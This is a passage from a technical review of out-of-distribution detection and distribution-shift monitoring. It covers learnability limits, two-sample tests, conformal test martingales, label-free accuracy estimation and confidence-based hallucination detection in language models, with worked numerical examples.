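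The density also depends on how we record the data. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the inputs 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If we record x² instead, the density is 5 at the first input and 0.56 at the second. The probability in Bayes' rule stays the same, because p and u change by the same factor.

Even with the right coordinates, a detailed density may capture differences that don't matter. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of individual breeds would score every dog as more unusual than any cat. Someone who wants to detect other animals would do better with a cruder model that represents only dogs and cats, not breeds. The choice depends on what the user counts as unfamiliar, which the data alone cannot determine.

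Experiments with real images show the same conflict between fit and detection. Li and colleagues fitted the model behind the Mahalanobis score, which uses one Gaussian per class, to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50. They then gradually replaced the model's covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. The fit to familiar images got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

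### When detection can be learned

In learning theory's version of the question, an algorithm sees only familiar examples and must produce a detector of unfamiliar inputs. The algorithm may face any of a given set of situations, each consisting of a distribution of familiar inputs and a distribution of unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable for that set if, as the number of examples grows, the detector's error in every situation approaches the lowest error possible for the type of detector the algorithm can produce.

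*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that detection is not learnable if one algorithm must handle every possible situation. The difficulty is that the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose an input is equally probable under both. The best detector accepts it if less than half of all inputs are unfamiliar and rejects it if more than half are. But the training examples are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't determine from them which detector to produce.

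Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this second impossibility result, under two mild conditions, for detectors with a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that counts how many points a type of detector can label in every possible way. For ordinary fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

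Digital images technically meet that requirement, but this helps little. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. The theorem requires a network flexible enough to accept or reject practically any set of them.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the earlier paper in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Both papers also contain positive results. For example, a nearest-neighbour detector can succeed if the input space is bounded and a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

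*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examined which conditions make detection possible. Fang and colleagues had required that a single number of examples be enough in every situation. Garov and Chaudhuri also considered a weaker requirement, non-uniform learnability, in which the number can depend on the situation.

Even this weaker requirement is impossible to meet if we know only that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Familiar inputs might fill the interval from 0 to 1, with unfamiliar ones outside it. Or the familiar inputs might be a billion separate points in that interval, with unfamiliar ones in the gaps between them. A thousand training examples would look much the same in both cases, but a good detector has to accept inputs from the gaps in the first case and reject them in the second. More examples would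 eventually reveal the separate points, but if there were enough additional points, the two cases would again be hard to distinguish.

Garov and Chaudhuri showed that when a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every such situation. If α is 0.1, this limit is 0.09, while a detector that accepts everything has an error of 0.1. An algorithm with no further knowledge can therefore guarantee an improvement of at most 0.01. They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough for learnability whenever a perfect detector exists.

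Further assumptions make detection learnable in some cases:

| What we know about the inputs | Learnable if the number of examples can vary? | Learnable with one fixed number? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes gradually | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
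| No overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No | No |
| The same, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

The last two rows apply to inputs with at least two dimensions. In the third row, the limit on how fast the density can change must be known in advance.

If unfamiliar inputs are always more than 0.1 away from familiar ones, the algorithm for the second row accepts everything within 0.1 of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the examples fill in the space. Nobody can say in advance how many examples are enough without knowing how large that space is.

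The number of examples needed can be impractical even when the size is known. If each example covers a length of 0.2, five can cover an interval of length 1. In ten dimensions, covering a cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 5¹⁰ examples, or nearly ten million.

Garov and Chaudhuri also extended the "no free lunch" theorem, a classic result that no learning algorithm works well on all problems. They showed that no fixed number of examples is enough for every situation if the possible regions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are varied enough to have an infinite VC dimension and the inputs can be distributed within them in any way.

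These are worst-case results. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks are better behaved, which is plausible, especially for far-OOD inputs. But familiar and unfamiliar inputs have to be separated in the features that the detector uses. People can easily tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, yet the features of the two overlapped in the three-class network, so a guarantee based on distance would not have applied to it. The unfamiliar objects in ImageNet's validation set also show that real inputs can be hard even when nobody designed them to be.

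### Origin or error?

Another reply is that many users need to know whether the model's answer is wrong, not where the input came from. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the inputs it answers correctly and argue that a safety monitor should reject inputs outside that scope. Unlike the training distribution, the scope depends on the model.

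One of their examples shows how detecting unfamiliar inputs can differ from detecting wrong answers. A network trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of images brightened by a factor of 2. If it received 1,000 of each, a detector that accepted every ordinary image and rejected every brightened one would discard 804 correct answers and keep 63 wrong ones. It is also unclear how much brightening makes an image unfamiliar, since accuracy drops gradually, to 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4.

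Guérin and colleagues tested six detectors on 27 unfamiliar sets with two networks each. Ranking the detectors by how well they recognized unfamiliar inputs did not identify the one that caught errors best. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger comparison that included new classes, corrupted images and new varieties of familiar classes. Plain softmax confidence was the best method overall, measured by the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise reports that no advanced score consistently beat softmax confidence on familiar medical images.

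In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) tested both goals on medical images. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then used images with rulers or annotations as the unfamiliar inputs. These images showed the same diseases, so the networks could still classify them correctly. Of the 16 methods tested, a version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers detected unfamiliar images best in all four combinations of data and network. The table compares its AUROCs with those of the MSP.

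| Images and network | Mahalanobis, unfamiliar inputs | Mahalanobis, errors | MSP, unfamiliar inputs | MSP, errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 0.807 | 0.617 | 0.493 | 0.640 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.738 | 0.568 | 0.519 | 0.620 |
| Breast, ResNet-18 | 0.774 | 0.539 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Breast, VGG16 | 0.768 | 0.520 | 0.524 | 0.624 |

The MSP was little better than chance at detecting the rulers and annotations. It predicted errors better than the Mahalanobis score did every time, but still not well. The highest AUROC any method reached for errors was 0.709, and that method's settings were tuned on the unfamiliar images.

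Predicting errors has its own weakness, because a model can be right for the wrong reason. Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the ruler or annotation out of all 478 unfamiliar images and compared the network's answers before and after. Images that the network got right only when the ruler or annotation was present made up a larger share of the unfamiliar images that the MSP accepted than of the original set. A monitor that tracks only errors would count these answers as successes, but they could turn into mistakes if rulers became common in photographs of a different condition.

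For new classes, detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors are mostly the same task. Any answer the three-class network gives for a dog is wrong, so an error monitor also has to flag the dog, using the same overlapping features. The reply from Guérin and colleagues is therefore strongest for covariate shift, where the model may still be right. Li and colleagues agree that users often want a model to cope with such changes instead of flagging them. A classifier that copes with changes in lighting gives the same answer in bright and dim light, so its outputs should reveal little about the light.

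A system can also use a separate score for each goal. Anthony and Kamnitsas first removed images that the Mahalanobis score flagged as unfamiliar, then those with a low MSP. The remaining answers were more accurate and fewer depended on the rulers or annotations, but the system rejected more images.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested this approach more broadly on the OpenOOD benchmarks. Their system accepts an answer only if one score indicates that the input is familiar and another indicates that the answer is likely to be correct. They chose the two thresholds that gave the best result on the test data. Under this procedure, two scores can never do worse than one, because one of the thresholds can be set to accept everything, so only the size of the improvement is informative. The improvement was substantial for far-OOD inputs but only marginal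 for near-OOD ones.

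## Detecting that a whole stream of data has shifted

A score too weak to flag a single unfamiliar input can still reveal a shift, because random differences between inputs average out over a large sample. Suppose a model's mean confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.15 before and after. If the confidences were normally distributed, the AUROC for telling a new input from an old one would be Φ(0.03 / (0.15 × √2)) = 0.56, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Chance is 0.5, so the confidence on one input would be almost no evidence of a shift.

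The mean confidence of n independent inputs has a standard error of 0.15/√n. For 100 inputs that is 0.015, so the new mean is two standard errors below the old one. Chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 2% of the time. For 1,000 inputs the standard error is 0.0047, and the same drop is 6.3 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance.

The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. Ten X-rays of one patient carry less information than X-rays of ten patients, so the mean confidence over a sample of related images varies more than the formula predicts. The mean can also stay the same during a serious shift, as it did for the earlier model, whose confidence remained 0.9 on every input when new classes arrived.

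### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test can compare whole distributions instead of just their means. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several such tests on image networks, and the best one overall used the network's own softmax outputs.

Engineers run held-out familiar images and new images through the network. For each class, they then compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

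Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of images to which the network gives that class a probability of at most z. If 62% of the old images and 74% of the new ones have a "cat" probability of at most 0.2, and no other cut-off gives a larger gap, Z is 0.12. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed.

A network with ten classes gives ten chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall rate at 5% under the Bonferroni correction, at least one p-value must be below 0.05/10 = 0.005 to signal a shift. With 500 images in each sample, Z then has to exceed about 0.11, so 0.12 is enough. With 100 in each, it has to exceed 0.24.

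Engineers can also train a second network, called a domain classifier, to tell old inputs from new ones. They train it on half of the old inputs and half of the new ones, then test it on the rest. If the data hasn't shifted and the two samples are the same size, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test inputs, its accuracy would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% would be strong evidence of a shift.

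Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts in MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing images of one class. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected at a 5% significance level.

| What the test compares | 20 new images | 100 | 500 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax outputs | 28% | 47% | 65% | 79% |
| Predicted classes only | 7% | 22% | 40% | 57% |
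| Domain classifier's accuracy with chance | 3% | 21% | 42% | 67% |
| Raw pixels | 15% | 36% | 47% | 72% |

The domain classifier did badly on small samples, probably because half of the images went into training it. Detection rates also differed widely between shifts, which the averages don't show. With 100 new images, the softmax test detected strong rotations and zooms 70% of the time, but detected the removal of images from one class only 7% of the time.

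Tests on a network's outputs have a theoretical justification under label shift, when only the class frequencies change. Suppose a network flags 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. It flags 34% of all X-rays if 34.2% of patients have pneumonia, but 10.7% if only 1.0% do. Engineers can also calculate the new rate of pneumonia from the share of X-rays flagged, without labels for the new X-rays: (0.107 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.01.

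This works only if the network flags the two groups at different rates and those rates stay the same. If a new scanner halved the false positive rate from 10% to 5%, the network would flag 5.75% of X-rays and the formula would give a pneumonia rate of −6%. A negative rate shows that an assumption is wrong, but a smaller drop in false positives could produce a plausible but wrong rate.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

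With enough data, a test can detect differences too small to matter. Rabanser and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of objects taken from one side and gave it photographs taken from the other. The tests detected the shift, but the network's accuracy did not fall. They even found a harmless shift between MNIST's standard training and test sets, where the training sixes lean slightly more to the right.

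To find out whether a shift was harmful, they obtained correct labels for the inputs that the domain classifier was most confident were new, then measured the network's accuracy on them. This required far fewer labels than checking the whole sample. But these are the most unusual inputs, so accuracy on them probably understates accuracy on the rest.

A more direct approach is to monitor the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore harmless shifts. Their monitor raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. If the original error rate is at most 12% and the tolerance is 5 points, the lower confidence bound on the average error since deployment has to exceed 17%. *Sequential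 change detection via backward confidence sequences*, by Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), describes a related scheme whose expected detection delay is shorter for more harmful shifts.

An error rate averaged since deployment reacts slowly after a long good period. If a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 days and then 30%, the average takes another 334 days to pass 15%, even if every error is known.

### Conformal prediction

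Conformal prediction turns a model's answer into a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Engineers score labelled examples that the model did not train on by how badly its prediction fits the correct label, for instance 1 minus the probability the model gives that label. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the set for a new input includes every label whose score is no higher than the 90th-lowest of the 99 scores.

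The guarantee requires the examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The score of the new input's correct label is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the label.

The model does not have to be calibrated, though a poor model produces large sets. The guarantee also holds only on average across inputs. If a rare kind of input makes up a tenth of the data, the sets could contain the correct label for 95% of the other inputs but only 45% of the rare ones.

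A shift breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a model predicts temperatures with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 degree. An interval of 1.64 degrees either side of the prediction covers 90% of the true values. If the standard deviation doubles, the same interval covers only 59%. If a tenth of a classifier's inputs start to come from new classes, its prediction sets cannot contain the correct labels for those inputs, and coverage drops from 90% to about 81%.

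Under covariate shift, engineers can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the examples that resemble the new inputs. The weight for an example x is q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of the old inputs and q is the density of the new ones. Engineers have to estimate this ratio, and the weighting does not help with kinds of input that the old data did not include.

### Testing every day

Repeating an ordinary test every day makes false alarms almost inevitable. If each day's test uses fresh data and has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%. Over a year, it is practically 100%. A stricter threshold would limit false alarms over a fixed number of tests, but it would delay real alarms, and monitoring often has no planned end.

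Conformal test martingales limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. For each new labelled input, the conformal p-value is the share of scores at least as high as that input's score, with ties broken at random. As long as the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the model starts making worse errors, small p-values become more common.

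The martingale is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the p-values are not uniform. It starts at 1, and a bet on small values multiplies it by 1.5 − p, where p is the next p-value. A p-value of 0.1 raises the wealth by 40%, and one of 0.9 lowers it by 40%. If the p-values are uniform, the average factor is 1, so the gambler cannot expect a profit from any strategy based on past p-values.

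By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. If the alarm goes off at a wealth of 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues and however often someone checks. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would trigger it, since 1.4¹⁴ is about 111.

An ordinary conformal martingale can also react to harmless shifts. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this with a second martingale that monitors only the inputs. When that martingale indicates a change, the system estimates the density ratio q(x)/p(x) to weight the scores in the main martingale. If the main martingale still raises an alarm, the new inputs probably differ too much from the old ones for the weights to correct. If the main martingale raises an alarm while the second stays low, the relation between input and label has probably changed.

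On data from a medical spending survey, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of inputs in a way that did not push coverage below 90%. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. When they instead changed the relation between input and label, the weighted martingale needed an average of 116 inputs to detect the change. With the same 1% limit on false alarms, 537 were needed by a method from Podkopaev and Ramdas, which directly tracks how often the prediction sets miss the correct label. On two other datasets, the weighted martingale needed 190 and 173 inputs, compared with 603 and 803 for the other method. The ordinary martingale detected these changes about as fast as the weighted one, so the benefit of weighting is fewer unnecessary alarms.

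A gambler who has lost most of their wealth before a shift needs time to recover. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this by starting a new gambler at each time step and adding up the wealth of all of them. A false alarm will eventually happen, but the procedure guarantees a minimum average time before it does. With that minimum set to 20,000 inputs, the delay on the medical data was 102 inputs.

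### Monitoring with few labels or none

These martingales need the correct label for every input, which many deployed systems cannot get. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few correct labels with many supplied by another model. Suppose that, according to the other model's labels, the deployed model has an error rate of 20% on the unlabelled inputs and 22% on the labelled ones. If the correct labels give 26% on the labelled inputs, the method adds the difference of 4 points to the 20% and estimates an error rate of 24%. This correction removes the bias however bad the other model is, but a bad model makes the estimate noisier.

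In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. CIFAR-10 images gradually became noisier, and the average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, a method using only the labels raised one at about step 800, and a method using no labels never raised one. For a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the labels-only method. The combined method was faster in both cases, but the improvement was small compared with the total delay. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

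Disagreement between models can sometimes replace labels. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use a network with a probabilistic last layer to draw many sets of predictions for a batch of inputs. They measure how often each set differs from the network's average prediction and keep the highest rate. They repeat this on familiar batches to find the normal range, then raise an alarm if a new batch's rate is above the 90th percentile of the familiar rates.

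With 50 images, this method detected 99% of harmful shifts on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, compared with 87% for a test on the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, the figures were 74% and 12%. On a small heart disease dataset, its detection rate was 69%, but with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the method on real hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly changed, and the monitor raised few alarms. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures that included other ages, performance fell clearly and the monitor detected the shift, as did the rival methods. Because these tests used stored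 records, they don't show how hospital staff would respond to live alarms.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its confidences. If the model is right on 90% of held-out familiar inputs, the method sets a threshold that 90% of the model's confidences on those inputs exceed. If only 78% of the confidences on new data exceed that threshold, the predicted accuracy is 78%. The confidences don't have to equal the chance of being right, though temperature scaling on familiar data usually improved the estimates.

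An entropy-based version of this method was wrong by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new photographs and drawings of ImageNet classes, while using the mean confidence as the estimate was wrong by 6.0 points. The method's average errors rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points on four datasets that contained unfamiliar varieties of familiar classes.

Estimating accuracy from the share of confidences above a threshold fails completely if the relation between input and label changes while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a hospital revises its definition of pneumonia, which reverses the correct label for 20% of X-rays, regardless of whether the model was right about them before. Accuracy falls from 90% to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The X-rays have not changed, so 90% of the confidences still exceed the threshold and the estimate is still 90%. No method that uses only the inputs and the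 model's outputs can detect this kind of change.

Even when the inputs change, they may not be enough to work out the model's accuracy. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, and a shadow appears on 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and 30% of those without. A model that diagnoses pneumonia whenever it finds a shadow is right 80% of the time. Then the share of X-rays with a shadow falls from 60% to 36%. Covariate shift and label shift could both produce these same unlabelled X-rays. Under covariate shift, a shadow still means a 75% chance of pneumonia and its absence an 87.5% chance of no pneumonia, so accuracy rises to 83%. Under label shift, only 10% of patients now have pneumonia, and accuracy falls to 72%.

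Garg and colleagues proved that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new data can be determined only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift are together enough to determine the new relation between input and label.

### How often the estimates work

Engineers can also estimate accuracy on new data from how often pairs of networks agree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when networks' accuracy on new data follows a straight line against their accuracy on familiar data, agreement between pairs of networks usually follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so engineers can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy. If the fitted line were 0.8 times the familiar value minus 0.05, a network with 90% accuracy on familiar data would have a predicted accuracy of 67% on new data. The method uses only predicted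 classes, so it does not require calibrated confidences.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting performance on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between the models' predicted and actual performance. Thresholded confidence and agreement were among the four best methods, with correlations above 0.7 on 19 and 20 of the 29 datasets respectively. The table shows how much the results varied.

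| New data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted images) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected images) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| iWildCam (new camera locations) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17 (a different hospital) | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert (the patient group with the worst results) | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Both methods did very well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used, and badly on several real shifts. Shortcuts may explain some of the failures. In a set of celebrity photographs, most blond people in the training data were women, so models confidently classified blond men as not blond. Models that learn the same shortcut also agree on wrong answers.

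A high rank correlation does not guarantee an accurate estimate, because a method that overestimated every model by 20 points would still rank them perfectly. Ranking models is also a different task from noticing that one model has got worse. On Camelyon17, disagreement worked well for Nguyen and colleagues as a sign that a model had got worse, yet agreement ranked the models in roughly the wrong order.

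### A real shift in weather data

Corrupted photographs are convenient for tests, but deployed systems face shifts that nobody designed. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) released three large datasets from industrial services, including one that Yandex uses for live weather forecasts. The forecasting models' training data came from tropical, dry and mild climates between September 2018 and early April 2019. The shifted test data came from snowy and polar climates between mid-May and early July 2019.

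Accuracy in predicting the type of precipitation fell from 66.7% on familiar climates to 44.5% on the shifted data. An ensemble of ten models did only slightly better, at 68.2% and 46.7%. The ensemble's typical error in predicting temperature rose from 1.5 to 2.4 degrees Celsius. The climate and the season changed together, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

In weather forecasting, the correct answer is soon known, so a monitor can track the actual errors instead of relying on confidence or disagreement. When a model predicts a patient's health in five years, the errors are known too late for this to be useful.

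### Recalibrating for the new data

After detecting a shift, engineers may want to correct the model's confidence before they have new labels. One way is to repeat temperature scaling with the density-ratio weights described above. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that needs only the model's outputs on the new data. They corrupt labelled familiar images at several strengths and fit a temperature to each version. For each new batch, they use the temperature from the version on which the model's mean confidence is closest to its mean confidence on the batch.

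For example, if the mean confidence is 0.90 on clean images, 0.84 on mildly corrupted ones and 0.76 on strongly corrupted ones, a new batch with a mean of 0.77 gets the temperature for strong corruption. The corruption need not match the real shift. In one of their tests, the temperature from pixelated images worked well for images that had been stretched and warped. A simpler version fits one temperature to all the corrupted images together, using them much like the texture photographs that Roschewitz and colleagues added.

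This assumes that batches with similar confidence also have similar accuracy. But blurred photographs of familiar animals and clear photographs of unfamiliar ones could both have a mean confidence of 0.77. The model might be right about most of the blurred animals, but it would be wrong about every unfamiliar one, and no positive temperature could lower its confidence on the unfamiliar animals to zero.

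## Unfamiliar inputs for language models

The methods so far assume that we can specify the training distribution, which is hard for a large language model. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller collections, for example to follow instructions. They rarely publish this text, and the pretraining data cover so many subjects that few ordinary inputs are unfamiliar. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) add in *AP-OOD* that training in several phases makes it ambiguous which distribution counts as familiar.

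### Unfamiliar to what?

Whether an input is out-of-distribution for a language model depends on which training data we compare it with. Suppose a publisher fine-tunes a pretrained model to summarize news articles, and a user pastes in a recipe. The recipe is unlike the fine-tuning examples, but the pretraining data probably included many recipes, so the model may summarize this one well.

An input can be foreign to the task, such as a tax question put to a hospital chatbot, which the operator may want to flag even if the model could answer it well. It can be foreign to the fine-tuning data, like the recipe. Or it can be beyond what the model can answer correctly, which is close to what Guérin and colleagues call being outside the model's scope. For example, a question about a minor official's birthday looks like thousands of questions that a general assistant handles well, but the model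 may answer it incorrectly.

Only the last definition works without a record of the training data or the intended use. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* therefore treats a model's uncertainty as a useful proxy for distribution shift. As with image classifiers, the proxy is imperfect, because uncertainty about an answer is not the same as unfamiliarity with the input.

### The confidence of chat models

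When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, its confidence is the probability it assigns to that letter, and calibration means the same as for any classifier. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models, which have only been pretrained, were well calibrated on such questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Pretraining encourages calibration because its loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token. Fine-tuning a chat model to give answers that people prefer does not provide this incentive.

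Plaut and colleagues later tested 15 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. The models were miscalibrated at every level of ability, but their top probability still predicted whether an answer was right, and did so better in the more capable models. A system that only needs to pick out doubtful answers can therefore use these probabilities, although 0.95 doesn't mean a 95% chance of being right.

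Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, shows how wrong such a reading can be. Two chat models, Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral 8x7B, answered yes-or-no questions about whether a text was positive or a statement was true. The table gives the share of answers with at least 0.95 confidence and the accuracy of those answers.

| Test | Phi-3.5, share | Phi-3.5, accuracy | Mixtral, share | Mixtral, accuracy |
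| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 98% | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| Social media posts | 96% | 78% | 99% | 68% |
| Factual statements | 97% | 84% | 100% | 73% |

Both models gave nearly every answer high confidence, so the threshold removed almost no errors. After temperature scaling fitted on film reviews, Phi-3.5's answers above the threshold were 95% accurate on other film reviews but only 84% accurate on the posts, much like the image classifiers in earlier sections. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the figures may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

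### Comparing answers by meaning

Longer answers have no single obvious confidence. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of four tokens has a probability of 0.66 and one of twenty tokens has 0.12. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the logarithms:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ),

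where T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability of token t. It is 1.11 for both answers. A lower perplexity means that the model found its own words more predictable.

Perplexity still measures uncertainty about wording. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, tries to measure uncertainty about meaning instead. The system samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model gives these five answers when asked for the capital of Australia:

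| Sampled answer | Group |
| --- | --- |
| Canberra | A |
| It's Canberra. | A |
| The capital is Canberra. | A |
| Canberra, not Sydney | A |
| Sydney | B |

All five answers are worded differently, so the entropy over wordings is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the maximum for five answers. The entropy over meanings is only 0.72 bits, because four of the five answers are in group A. If the answers had named five different cities, both entropies would be 2.32 bits.

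The method works best for short factual answers. Two valid solutions to a mathematical problem can take quite different steps, which makes it difficult to group the full texts by meaning. Sampling also multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

### Wrong answers as a detection problem

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, detect hallucinations without repeated sampling. They treat each step of text generation as a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class, and then apply out-of-distribution detection scores designed for image classifiers. They count any incorrect answer as a hallucination.

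Their more successful score measures how close the model was to choosing a different token. Let z be the feature vector entering the last layer and w_c the weights of token c. If the model's top choice is token a, the distance from z to the boundary with token c is at least

|(w_a − w_c)ᵀz + b_a − b_c| / ‖w_a − w_c‖,

where b_a and b_c are constants that the last layer adds. The numerator is the gap between the two logits. If the gap is 3 and the weight vectors are 2 apart, the feature vector would have to move 1.5 units before the other token became the top choice. The score divides this distance by how far z lies from the average training feature, averages over the most likely alternatives, and then averages over all the tokens in the answer. A small value marks the answer as suspicious.

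Only the developer can compute the average training feature, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where all logits are as close to equal as possible, which can be computed from the model's weights alone. For a related score, using this point gave an AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.628 for an average computed from one benchmark's training questions.

The table gives AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones. CSQA tests common sense, and GSM8K and AQuA test mathematics. "Asking the model" means prompting it to judge whether its own answer is true, a method from Kadavath and colleagues.

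| Score | Llama-3.2-3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen-2.5-7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| Asking the model | 0.477 | 0.510 | 0.394 | 0.680 | 0.703 | 0.729 |
| Distance to boundary | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

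The boundary distance was the best of these scores every time and added only about 2% to the time per token. The comparison puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage, though, because Liu and colleagues sampled only three answers per question. If entropy is computed by counting the answers in each group, three samples allow only three values (0, 0.92 and 1.58 bits), so many questions get the same score. The advantage of the new scores can also shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long.

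These AUROCs don't show that the scores detect unfamiliar inputs, because the questions came from ordinary benchmarks and a model can get a familiar type of sum wrong. The boundary distance measures uncertainty about the next token, so it belongs with the scores that predict errors.

### Text unlike the fine-tuning examples

AP-OOD applies when engineers do have the fine-tuning data. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on PEGASUS, a model fine-tuned to summarize BBC news articles. Earlier detectors averaged the feature vectors of all the tokens in a text and used the average to compute a Mahalanobis distance.

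Averaging a text's token features can hide what makes the text unusual. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, with features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has two tokens with features near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). All the averages are near (0, 0), so no method that uses only the average can separate familiar texts from unfamiliar ones.

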